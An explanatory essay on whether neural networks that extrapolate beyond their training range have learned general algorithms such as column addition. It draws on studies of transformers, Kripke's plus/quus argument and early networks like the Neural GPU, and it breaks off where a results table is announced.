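# Extrapolation beyond the training range as evidence that a neural network has learned a general algorithm

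## Algorithms, heuristics and tests outside the training range

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match the correct outputs for a set of example inputs. Nobody specifies the method the trained network uses to solve the task, and working it out from the weights is hard. Researchers therefore often study how the network behaves on new inputs. For example, they train it on short additions and then test it on long ones.

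The training range is the set of inputs that training could have produced, and extrapolation is correct behaviour on inputs outside it. Many researchers treat extrapolation as evidence that a network has learned a general algorithm, meaning one finite procedure that gives the right answer for every input of the task, whatever its size. Good performance could instead come from a heuristic, a rule that gives the right answer on some inputs but carries no guarantee on the rest. Arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks suit this question because every input has one correct output. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) therefore called a low error rate on one distribution of inputs unsatisfying in this domain.

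### Two ways to add

Decimal addition as schools teach it starts at the last digit. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, state the rule as a short recursion. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry that comes into it, with $c_0 = 0$. Then

$$T_i = a_i + b_i + c_i, \qquad s_i = T_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor T_i / 10 \rfloor$$

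where $s_i$ is the digit to write and $c_{i+1}$ the carry to pass on. For 147 + 255 the units give 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 402.

When two numbers are added column by column, each column has two digits with ten possible values each and a carry with two, which gives 200 possible cases. A table of these cases, applied from right to left, can add numbers of any length, so this is a general algorithm. The carry is the difficult part because it can affect distant columns. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, so the carry from the units passes through them and changes the hundreds digit. A run of neighbouring digits through which a single carry passes is called a carry chain, and in 99,999 + 1 it runs the whole length of the number.

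Suppose a program writes the answer from left to right, as language models normally do, and works out each carry by looking only one column ahead. It carries if the next pair of digits adds to 10 or more, doesn't carry if the pair adds to 8 or less, and picks at random if the pair adds to exactly 9. This works for 147 + 293, since 4 + 9 = 13. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add to 9, so half the time the program writes the first digit as 3 instead of 4.

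A heuristic's coverage is the share of a given set of inputs on which it is right. Baeumel and colleagues put this heuristic's coverage at 97.4% for the first digit of a three-digit sum, but they treat the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add to 9, so the heuristic is right about 95% of the time. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, two openly available language models that write one digit at a time, scored between 94.6% and 98.0% on that digit. Those scores are consistent with either figure, so the averages alone are weak evidence that the models use the heuristic. Baeumel and colleagues found stronger evidence by sorting additions by carry pattern into five sets of 100. The models did well on three sets but struggled on the two in which the tens digits add to 9, with or without a carry from the units.

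Coverage also depends on the choice of inputs. With random 20-digit numbers, the one-column rule gets the entire sum right only a little more than a third of the time, because each column is another chance for the digits to sum to 9.

A network can also combine many heuristics to reach a correct answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four language models answer short arithmetic prompts. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (single units of the network) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the correct answers, and most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One became active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raised the scores of all the candidate answers in that range. No single neuron of this kind determines the result, but small increases from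 many of them combine to give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a robust algorithm and memorised answers. Every number in their Llama prompts was between 0 and 1,000, so the finding doesn't show how a network might handle a 30-digit sum.

### Why a held-out test may not tell them apart

The standard check in machine learning is to train a network on a random subset of the examples and test it on the rest. This held-out test detects a network that has only memorized its training examples. It is much worse at detecting heuristics, because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so a heuristic that works on the training inputs will usually work on the test inputs too.

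*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network scored well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance once the shapes changed corners, because it had learned the locations. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all give the right label on the held-out pictures, so accuracy on those pictures cannot show which one the network uses.

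In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the 10,000 possible problems, it reached 100% accuracy on the rest. They then trained it again on over 95% of the problems, leaving out only the block of 441 in which both numbers lie from 40 to 60. The model still did well near the edges of the block but failed towards its middle. A random split gives every test problem close neighbours in the training data (46 + 48 beside 47 + 48, for instance), so a method that relies on those neighbours can score perfectly. When they shrank the block to a side of 10, accuracy returned to 100%, presumably because no problem in it was then far from a training example.

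Perfect scores can also hide differences between copies of the same network. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports sorting networks that all score perfectly at the training length but contain two different solutions, only one of which works on longer lists.

### Three ways out of the training range

An input can be new and still lie inside the training range. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained networks on 30 million additions of numbers with 1 to 40 digits. There are roughly 10^80 pairs of 40-digit numbers, so practically every 40-digit test sum was new to the network. These sums were still inside the range, since the same sampling could have produced them.

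The most common way to test outside the training range is to use longer inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of training on 10-digit additions and testing on 20-digit ones. Success on sequences longer than any in training is called length generalization.

Test inputs can also contain larger numbers than the training inputs without being longer. Some networks receive each number as a single quantity, so 7 and 7,000 each fill one input slot. If such a network was trained only on numbers up to 100, then 300 + 450 is outside the training range, although the input is still two numbers. When a network receives numbers digit by digit, numbers with more digits also make the input longer, so testing on them requires extrapolation in both size and length.

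The remaining case is a new combination of familiar parts, such as the block of pairs that Hu and colleagues left out of training. The training data included many sums with 47 and many with 48, but never 47 + 48 or any other pair from the block.

### How the networks process a sequence

Both kinds of network that matter most here work on tokens, the pieces of one or more characters into which software splits the input. Mistral and Gemma receive 147 as three tokens, while Llama-3 receives it as one. As Bie, Dick and colleagues describe in *AI-rithmetic* (2026), GPT-5's software splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, and any one or two remaining digits form the last token. So 1234 becomes 123 and 4 while 567 stays whole, and the units digits of the two numbers are in tokens of different lengths.

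A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step it applies the same weights to the state and the next token to get a new state. An input twice as long takes twice as many steps. Addition fits this design well if the network reads the pairs of digits from right to left, because the state then has to hold only the current carry.

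A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The central operation in each layer is attention, in which every position produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares a position's query with the keys of that position and the earlier ones, then averages their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. This lets the position that produces an answer digit draw on the two relevant digits from far back in the input. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately.

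This arithmetic doesn't fix the number of tokens, so one set of weights can run on inputs of any length, but the number of layers is fixed. The transformers trained from scratch in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had six layers, and would use the same six for a 300-digit sum as for a three-digit one. A transformer therefore cannot loop within a single pass until the work is finished. But it produces its output one token at a time, adding each new token to the input and running again, and this repetition serves as an outer loop.

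The order in which a network writes the digits of a sum affects how easily it learns addition. In the usual order, the highest digit comes first and can depend on every digit below it, so the network has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on reversed answers, with 128 + 367 giving 594 instead of 495. Each output digit then depends only on two input digits and the carry from the previous step, and the networks learned from far fewer examples.

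Attention by itself takes little account of order, so it could confuse 12 with 21. Transformers therefore use position encodings, which represent where each token is in the sequence. In the simplest version, each position has its own vector, which the network combines with the token's vector before the first layer. If no training sequence was longer than 50 tokens, the network has not been trained to use the vector for position 51. Newer encodings are designed to avoid this problem.

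A transformer can also do more with a scratchpad, or chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer. Lee and colleagues used a short form in which the scratchpad for 128 + 367 records a digit and a carry for each column (5 and 1, then 9 and 0, then 4 and 0) before the result, 495. The model then has to work out only one column in each pass.

Hu and colleagues repeated their block experiment with scratchpads. The model now solved 42 + 43 but failed on 47 + 48, because the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column had never occurred in training. They take this as proof that a scratchpad does not lead to rule-based reasoning. That seems too strong, because a network that ran the column procedure correctly but lacked one entry in its 200-entry table would fail on the same problems.

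### Seeds and exact match

A network's weights start as random numbers determined by a number called the seed, which often also sets the order of the training examples. The seed can strongly affect extrapolation. In 2024 experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained ten transformers that differed only in their initial weights. All ten were perfect on lengths inside the training range, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. The headline result, over 98% accuracy on 100-digit additions after training on at most 40 digits, comes from the best of ten runs.

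Most of these studies score by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is correct. This score falls with length even if the network's method stays the same. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, gets a 20-digit answer right 82% of the time and a 100-digit answer right 37% of the time. Bie and colleagues found that the carrying errors of several recent language models roughly follow this pattern, with a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of getting $n$ difficult carries right if each one goes wrong with probability $p$. Accuracy that falls as the sums get longer may therefore reflect a correct procedure with occasional errors.

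### The two inferences

When a network succeeds outside its training range, researchers infer that it has learned a general algorithm. Training corrects a network only inside that range, so a heuristic that works there need not work beyond it. If a network trained on 10-digit sums also answers 20-digit sums, a general procedure seems the best explanation. Zhou and colleagues (2023) more cautiously call such success an indication. The inference depends on heuristics failing on the particular longer inputs in the test. A rule that looks one column ahead for carries would fail on many random 20-digit sums, but a rule that looks ten columns ahead would get almost all of them right.

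Researchers infer from failure outside the training range that a network has not learned the algorithm. Lee and colleagues found that networks struggled to add numbers longer than those in training, and even numbers of a single length omitted from within the training range. They concluded that the networks had learned a mapping tied to the trained lengths rather than a flexible algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how Llama-3 adds, similarly argues that when large language models add well in ordinary notation but fail with unfamiliar symbols, the failures "imply reliance on surface patterns".

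A network that fails on an input outside its training range does not, as a whole, carry out a general algorithm, because a general algorithm would be right on every input. The failure shows that the network has learned only heuristics only if nothing else could have caused the error. When adding long numbers, for example, a network could also fail because it uses position vectors that were never trained, has too few layers for a long carry chain, or makes one mistake in a hundred columns.

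## What counts as learning an algorithm, and how extrapolation bears on it

The statement that a network has learned to add can mean three different things. It can mean that the network gives the right sum for every input in a stated set, such as all pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits. It can mean that the same weights would give the right sum for numbers of any length. Or it can mean that the network follows a particular procedure, such as adding column by column from the units leftwards and carrying.

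One of these claims can be true while another is false. A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 gives the right answer for those sums but has no entry for 100 + 1. A network might also run the column procedure correctly for six columns but have too few layers to continue. The claim about steps would then be true up to six columns, but the claim of uniformity would be false.

Uniformity is a strict requirement for a transformer. One set of weights can run on inputs of any length, but Zhou and colleagues (2023) stress that a single transformer must solve the task at every length, rather than a different transformer for each length.

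A test on longer inputs directly checks the claim about answers, since every correct sum is an instance of it. Success also supports uniformity, but it is much weaker evidence about steps. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives quicksort and mergesort as two different algorithms for one function. Quicksort picks an item, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and treats each group the same way. Mergesort sorts the two halves of the list and then merges them. Both return the same output for every list of numbers, so outputs alone cannot show which of the two a network uses, however long the lists are.

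Even when every step of two procedures is visible, it is hard to say whether they are the same algorithm. The strictest definition counts every program as its own algorithm, while the loosest counts all programs with the same results as one, which would make quicksort and mergesort the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no equivalence relation between these extremes is suitable, partly because people can reasonably disagree about whether two particular programs implement the same algorithm.

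Researchers who study the insides of networks ran into this problem when several groups analysed networks that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) and disagreed about the method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) explains the disagreement using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description, which cover what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts carry out the solution. Networks whose internal circuits looked different turned out to share a solution at a more abstract level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the distinction between Marr's second and third levels is less clear in neural networks. Whether a network "uses the column algorithm" can therefore depend on how abstractly one describes that algorithm.

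An example from psychology suggests caution in inferring the steps a system follows from its behaviour. Some researchers have inferred from people's behaviour that human thought manipulates symbols according to rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks undermine much of this evidence because they behave similarly.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, compared language models' answers with their steps. The prompt gave the models the column procedure as a rule that handles one column per call, and the models had to write out the state at every call and then the sum. On 100 five-digit problems, the openly available model Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of states. The written steps alone don't show whether the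 model found the other 66 sums in some other way or ran the rule but wrote down the states incorrectly.

Extrapolation can still provide evidence about the steps a network uses by ruling some out. A memorised table of short sums doesn't contain the answers to longer ones, so a network that answers longer sums correctly must do something other than look up answers in it. The network's errors can rule out further possibilities. If it fails only when a carry has to pass through more than three columns, it probably uses only a limited number of columns to compute each digit.

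### Finite systems and the person who errs on 50-digit sums

No physical system is right on every input. A model accepts a limited number of tokens, and the hardware stores every number with limited precision. Attention also becomes less exact as sequences grow, because softmax, the formula that turns match scores into averaging weights, always gives every position some weight. If the right position scores 10 points higher than all the others, it gets over 99% of the weight in a sequence of 100 tokens but only 18% in a sequence of 100,000. Zhou and colleagues avoid this in their theoretical definition by letting a transformer's parameters take infinite values. They expect the accuracy of real networks to decline somewhat with length because of limited precision and noisy training, among other causes.

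Uniformity therefore has to be a claim about an idealised version of the network, with unlimited memory and exact arithmetic. Linguists similarly distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually produces when tired or distracted.

A person who adds two 50-digit numbers on paper and makes a mistake in one column out of a hundred gets the whole sum right only about 60% of the time, yet nobody would conclude that she can't add. Her mistakes follow no pattern, she makes fewer of them if she has more time, and she can find them when she checks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* likewise says that sometimes forgetting to carry a digit casts no doubt on whether a person means addition by "+".

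The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a systematic error in which someone called Smith regularly carries incorrectly and answers 28 to 19 + 19. The procedure Smith runs is not a correct procedure for addition, and extra time would not fix it, even though we would still like to say that Smith means addition. For a network, the relevant question is which procedure it runs, so we have to distinguish systematic errors from random slips.

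Barman and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a rule should either keep working on longer inputs or get worse gradually as it reaches limits such as memory and precision. They take a sudden collapse outside the training range as a sign that the model learned patterns tied to that range.

In their experiment with the supplied addition rule, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% at 5 digits to 39% at 35 digits. If the model made mistakes at a constant rate per column, 90% at 5 columns would imply $0.9^7$, or about 48%, at 35 columns. With 100 problems at each length, the gap between 48% and 39% could easily be due to chance. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0% over the same range, although a constant rate would have left it at about 25%. Random slips at a fixed rate could therefore explain Qwen's decline but not Llama's. However, Qwen's records of the steps were mostly incorrect,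 which is a reason not to conclude that it was following the supplied rule with occasional slips.

A sudden collapse in accuracy beyond the training range doesn't prove that a network failed to learn the algorithm, either. Many people can add three-digit numbers in their heads but not eight-digit ones, even though they know the procedure, because they can't hold all the digits in memory. Untrained position vectors could cause an equally sharp drop in a network's accuracy.

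Someone who blames performance can excuse any failure unless they name the interfering factor and predict what will happen without it. For a person who makes mistakes on a 50-digit sum, the prediction is that they will make fewer with more time. For a network, it could be that more precise arithmetic will restore the lost accuracy without any change to the weights.

### Plus and quus

Perfect performance on a test still leaves open which rule produced it. The philosopher Saul Kripke put this problem in its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that a person has never added numbers of 57 or more and now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic claims that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus:

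$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All the person's earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, and the quus answer to 68 and 57 is 5. Kripke grants that the suggestion that the person meant quus is "absolutely wild". But he argues that if it is false, some fact about the person must show this, and he examines many candidates without finding such a fact. Further answers don't help, because the sceptic can always move the point where the two functions diverge beyond them. Kripke considers a function that agrees with addition on all numbers small enough for a person to add in a lifetime and gives 5 for the rest.

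Kripke's sceptic accepts that the person calculates and remembers perfectly, and asks what makes it true that the person meant one function by "plus" and not the other. Networks raise a more modest problem. If a network always picks the highest-scoring token, its weights determine its output for every input it can process, so there is a fact about which function it computes on those inputs, but researchers cannot check every input.

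The remaining problem is underdetermination, because any finite set of answers fits infinitely many rules. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. To choose one, a learner needs an assumption that does not come from the data. In machine learning this is the inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions among all that fit the data. Delétang and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the training method and the distribution of the initial weights.

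Quus is far-fetched as an account of what a person computes, but functions like it are ordinary in neural networks. Examples include the rule that looks ten columns ahead for carries and the function computed by a network whose position vectors are untrained beyond a certain length.

One reply to Kripke is that addition is the simpler hypothesis. The philosopher David Lewis similarly proposed that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Critics object that people know directly what they mean by "plus", without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. This objection has little force for networks, because researchers have to infer from outside what a network computes. But they need evidence that training favours functions that are simple in the relevant sense. For a six-layer transformer, a limited look-ahead might well be simpler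 than a full carry chain. Zhou and colleagues propose measuring simplicity by the length of a program in RASP-L, a small language whose programs correspond to computations a transformer can perform at every input length. They present their conjecture as a way to predict extrapolation and do not claim that the trained weights match those of the program.

A strong enough assumption can completely determine how a function extends beyond the known examples. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that take a list and return a list, such as one that turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. Given only that example, the function might reverse [2, 4, 3] or return it unchanged. The paper then adds two requirements: replacing the items with others must not change how the function rearranges them, and removing all items of some kind before applying the function must give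 the same result as removing them afterwards.

We can now work out the output for [2, 4, 3] by removing one item at a time. Without the 4, the input is [2, 3], so 3 must come before 2 in the output. Without the 3, it is [2, 4], and since every pair has to behave like the first, 4 must come before 2. Without the 2, it is [4, 3], so 3 must come before 4. The only list that fits is [3, 4, 2]. The same reasoning works at any length, so one example with two items fixes the function for all lists.

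This result doesn't show that a trained network extrapolates, because the network would still have to be shown to meet the two requirements. The theorem also doesn't cover addition, because functions that meet the removal requirement never put a new item in the output, and 4 + 5 produces a 9, which is in neither input. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could question the requirements themselves.

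Uniformity raises another difficulty because it concerns lengths that a network can't currently process. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied to Kripke that a glass can be disposed to break on a distant star although nobody could get it there, and that a person's disposition to add might likewise extend to enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would be unchanged on the star, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain. Some networks are like the glass. If a formula gives the position encoding for any position, researchers can add memory and run the same weights on a longer input. If the network has only a table of learned vectors, someone has to choose new vectors for the extra positions, and what the network "would do" depends on that choice.

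### Comparing likelihoods

The two inferences from extrapolation can be written as a comparison of probabilities. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the weights hold a general procedure, correct at every length except where limits such as precision or position encoding interfere. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that they hold only heuristics. For a test result $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A)\,P(E \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}$$

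where $P(A)$ is the prior, the probability of $A$ before the test, and $P(E \mid A)$ is the probability of the result if $A$ is true. All the figures below are illustrative, and none comes from an experiment.

Suppose the prior probability that a network has learned the algorithm is 0.2, and that it passes a test on longer inputs with probability 0.9 if it has learned the algorithm and 0.3 if it relies on heuristics. After a pass, the probability that it has learned the algorithm is $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24)$, or about 0.43. This is more than double the prior, but heuristics are still more likely. If a network with heuristics would pass with probability only 0.02, the same result would raise the probability of the algorithm to about 0.92.

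Suppose the position encoding breaks down on long inputs, so that a network fails with probability 0.95 if it has the algorithm and 0.98 if it has heuristics. Failure lowers the probability that the network has the algorithm from 0.2 to only 0.195. On either of the other two tests, failure would lower it to about 0.03 or less.

| Test (illustrative) | Chance of passing with the algorithm | Chance of passing with heuristics | P(algorithm) after a pass | P(algorithm) after a failure |
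|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long inputs that some heuristics can handle | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Long inputs chosen to defeat heuristics | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Long inputs on which the position encoding breaks down | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

This method cannot distinguish addition from a quus-like rule that departs from it only beyond the tested lengths. Both rules pass the test equally often, so the result doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities, and only the prior can favour one over the other.

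The hypothesis $H$ also covers many different heuristics, and its chance of passing is an average over them. The figure of 0.3 could mean that 70% of heuristic networks look one column ahead and always fail, while 30% look ten columns ahead and always pass. After a pass, only the second group remains. Those networks would rarely fail another set of random sums, even longer ones, but they would fail on a carry chain of more than ten columns. Two tests with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would together raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.69, but only if a heuristic that passes the first test is no more likely than other heuristics to pass the second.

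Results across random seeds help to estimate the probability that a network that extrapolates has learned the algorithm. Price and colleagues trained copies of the Neural GPU, an early network designed to learn algorithms, and found that only a fraction of the seeds led to over 99% accuracy on much longer inputs. Suppose that one network in ten passes such a test. If networks with the algorithm pass with probability 0.9 and networks that rely on heuristics pass with probability 0.02, then about 9% of all the networks have the algorithm, and a network that passes has it with probability 0.82. But if networks that rely on heuristics pass with probability 0.1, one in ten could pass even if none has the algorithm.

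Delétang and colleagues report the best of ten seeds because it better indicates whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm. That is sensible for studying the architecture, but the best run doesn't show what a typical run learns.

### The premises of each inference

Inferring that a network has learned a general algorithm from its success on longer inputs requires a reasonable prior, meaning that the architecture can represent a procedure that works at every length and training has some chance of finding it. The test must also include inputs on which the heuristics that training could plausibly produce would fail. Length alone doesn't guarantee this, since the Neural GPUs that did well on long random sums failed on many sums with long carry chains. Generalizing from the tested lengths to all lengths also requires assuming that training has an inductive bias towards the general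 procedure over rules that break down just beyond the tested lengths.

These premises support the claim about answers and, less certainly, the claim about uniformity. To conclude that the network follows particular steps, researchers also need evidence from inside the network, or a pattern of errors that other procedures would not produce.

We can infer from a network's failure that it relies on heuristics only if a network that had learned the algorithm would probably have passed. Researchers therefore have to rule out position encoding, too few layers and occasional slips as causes of the failure. If they can't, the failure still refutes uniformity but leaves open whether the network learned a general procedure.

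## Early networks trained to run procedures on longer inputs

Between 2014 and 2017, several groups built neural networks to learn procedures such as copying, sorting and adding from examples, a line of work called neural program induction. Tests on inputs longer than those in training became the usual way to judge these networks. Cai, Shin and Song wrote in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) that researchers had used no other measure. The networks differed in how much of the procedure their designers supplied, and this affects what success on longer inputs shows.

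### Copying with an external memory

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a network, called the controller, to a separate memory with 128 locations, each holding a vector of 20 numbers. A normal computer reads one location at a time, but training by small weight adjustments needs operations that change smoothly. The Neural Turing Machine therefore reads a weighted average of all the locations:

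$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_i w(i)\,\mathbf{M}(i), \qquad \sum_i w(i) = 1$$

Here $\mathbf{M}(i)$ is the vector at location $i$ and $w(i)$ is its weight. If one location has almost all the weight, the result is almost exactly the vector stored there. Writing changes each location in proportion to its weight.

The controller can find a location by its content or by shifting the previous weights along the memory. A shift is rarely exact. If it puts weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three neighbouring locations, the focus blurs further at every step. The machine corrects this by raising each weight to a power and rescaling. Squaring those three weights, for example, puts 97% of the total back on the middle location.

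In their main experiment, Graves and colleagues trained the Neural Turing Machine to read a sequence of 1 to 20 random 8-bit vectors and reproduce it from memory. They wanted to know whether the network had learned a compact program, and they called generalization "well beyond the range of the training data" the hallmark of such solutions. The Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. For comparison, Graves and colleagues trained an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps. Its copies deteriorated rapidly beyond 20 vectors.

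When copying a sequence of 120 vectors, the Neural Turing Machine wrote one vector twice, which pushed every later vector back by one place. An exact-match score would count this copy as a complete failure even though nearly all the steps were right. On sequences longer than 128 vectors, the network would run out of memory and overwrite its earlier entries. The number of weights does not depend on the size of the memory, so the weights do not impose this limit.

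Graves and colleagues also examined how the network used its memory, which is better evidence about its steps than the copies alone. The network wrote each vector to the next location, returned to the start when the input ended, and read the same locations in the same order. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, later reported highly accurate copies at six times the training length.

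Results on other tasks were more mixed. In one, the network had to repeat a sequence a given number of times and then write an end marker. Training used sequences of up to ten vectors, repeated up to ten times. The network could copy longer sequences and make more than ten copies, but it lost count and wrote an end marker after every copy beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues suggest that this happened because the input represented the number of repetitions as a single quantity, a representation that does not easily generalize beyond a fixed range.

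For sorting, the network received 20 vectors, each with a random priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities, in order of priority. Graves and colleagues did not test it on longer lists. They found that the network placed each vector at a memory location roughly proportional to its priority and read the memory from one end to the other. This works well when a few priorities are spread evenly over 128 locations. With more vectors or closely spaced priorities, several vectors would be placed at the same location, so success on 20 vectors gives little reason to expect success on 100.

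### High accuracy without a longer test

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained LSTMs to read short computer programs one character at a time and write the programs' output. They also trained LSTMs on addition and reported 99% accuracy on sums of two 9-digit numbers. The training and test sums came from the same distribution, so this result does not measure extrapolation.

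A high score is also easier to achieve than a high exact-match rate, because the score counts individual characters and the network receives the correct earlier digits before it writes each new one, a method called teacher forcing. If the network starts the answer to 147 + 255 with a 3, the scoring program replaces it with the correct 4 before the network writes the next digit. That 4 also reveals that the tens column produced a carry.

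Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledged that they did not know how far the network's method was from the correct algorithm. They described two shortcuts: adding each column without carrying, and memorising all sums of two-digit numbers and applying them to pairs of columns. On random 9-digit numbers, adding without carrying would get a little over half the digits right, and the two-digit table about three quarters. Neither explains a score of 99%, but a rule that predicts each carry from the next two columns to the right would get about 99.5% of digits right, because the carry is uncertain only when both of those columns add to 9. Zaremba and Sutskever suggested testing the network on very different examples but left this to future work.

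### Networks with stacks

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, gave a recurrent network one or more stacks. A stack is a list that can change only at the top, where a push adds an item and a pop removes one. As in the Neural Turing Machine, the operations are gradual. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a push and 0.1 to a pop, the new stack is a mixture of the two results in those proportions.

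The training data were streams of letters that followed simple counting rules, such as $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. A network can track this pattern by pushing onto a stack for each a and popping for each b, since the stack is empty when the b's should end. Joulin and Mikolov printed the actions of a trained network on a harder pattern with twice as many b's as a's. One stack grew with the a's and shrank with the b's, while another started to shrink only when the first was empty.

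The networks trained on sequences with $n$ below 20 and were tested on $n$ up to 60. Each network's score was the share of lengths at which it predicted every predictable letter correctly, so a network that succeeded only at its training lengths would score about 33%. Simple recurrent networks scored between 13% and 33% on the five patterns, and LSTMs scored between 68% and 100%. The stack networks scored 100% on four patterns and 43.3% on the fifth, in which the number of c's equals the combined number of a's and b's.

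Joulin and Mikolov then rounded the stack operations at test time, so that each step was a complete push or a complete pop. This raised the score from 43.3% to 100%. Since the weights had not changed, the original failure at long lengths came from small errors that accumulated during execution.

They also trained the stack networks to add binary numbers with a combined length below 20, and tested them on combined lengths up to 60. The networks generalized to longer numbers, but some runs overfitted, so results varied more than on the counting tasks. In one network that generalized, a stack recorded whether there was a carry by switching between two values. Delétang and colleagues later compared stack networks with other architectures on a larger set of formal languages.

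### How the Neural GPU works

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, replaced the memory and its moving heads with a grid that the network updates everywhere at once. Their network, the Neural GPU, works with binary numbers written lowest bit first. For example, it receives 5 + 14 as the nine symbols 1010+0111, and the correct output is 11001, which is 19.

The network first turns each symbol into a vector of 24 numbers. It writes these vectors into the first column of a grid that is four cells wide and as long as the input, here nine cells. All the other cells start at zero. Then it applies a convolution, an operation that computes a new value for each cell from the cell and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights at every place in the grid. Gates control how much of the old value each cell keeps. If $s$ is the whole grid, one gated convolution gives

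$$\text{CGRU}(s) = u \odot s + (1-u) \odot \tanh\big(U * (r \odot s) + B\big)$$

$$u = \sigma(U' * s + B'), \qquad r = \sigma(U'' * s + B'')$$

where $*$ is convolution, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the $U$s and $B$s are learned weights. The gate $u$ sets how much of the old grid survives. The gate $r$ sets how much of it goes into the new candidate values.

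The Neural GPU applies two such convolutions in turn and repeats the pair as many times as the input has symbols, so nine times for 5 + 14. Two 20-bit numbers make an input of 41 symbols and take 41 rounds, while two 2000-bit numbers take 4001. Every round uses the same roughly 30,000 weights. After the last round, the network reads the first column and picks the highest-scoring symbol for each cell.

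Information can move only a short distance in each round, but the number of rounds grows with the input, so the network can always combine information from distant digits. The growing number of rounds also lets it do enough computation to multiply. On an input of length $n$, it updates about $n$ groups of cells $n$ times, so the total work grows with $n^2$, while a recurrent network that reads its input once does work proportional to $n$. Kaiser and Sutskever compare the Neural GPU to a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all follow the same local rule, because such a grid can multiply two $n$-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to $n$. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) points out that memory is still limited because the number of cells is proportional to the length of the input, so tasks that need more would require padding the input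 with dummy symbols.

### No errors at 2000 bits

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on numbers with up to 20 bits, using 10,000 random examples for each length. Training mostly moved on to a longer length once the network got over 90% of answers right at the current one. To make learning easier, the network started with several sets of weights for different rounds, and training gradually forced them to become identical. Without this technique, the network had trouble fitting even the training examples for multiplication.

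They compared it with Joulin and Mikolov's stack network and with an LSTM that could use attention to look back at its input. The table gives exact-match scores.

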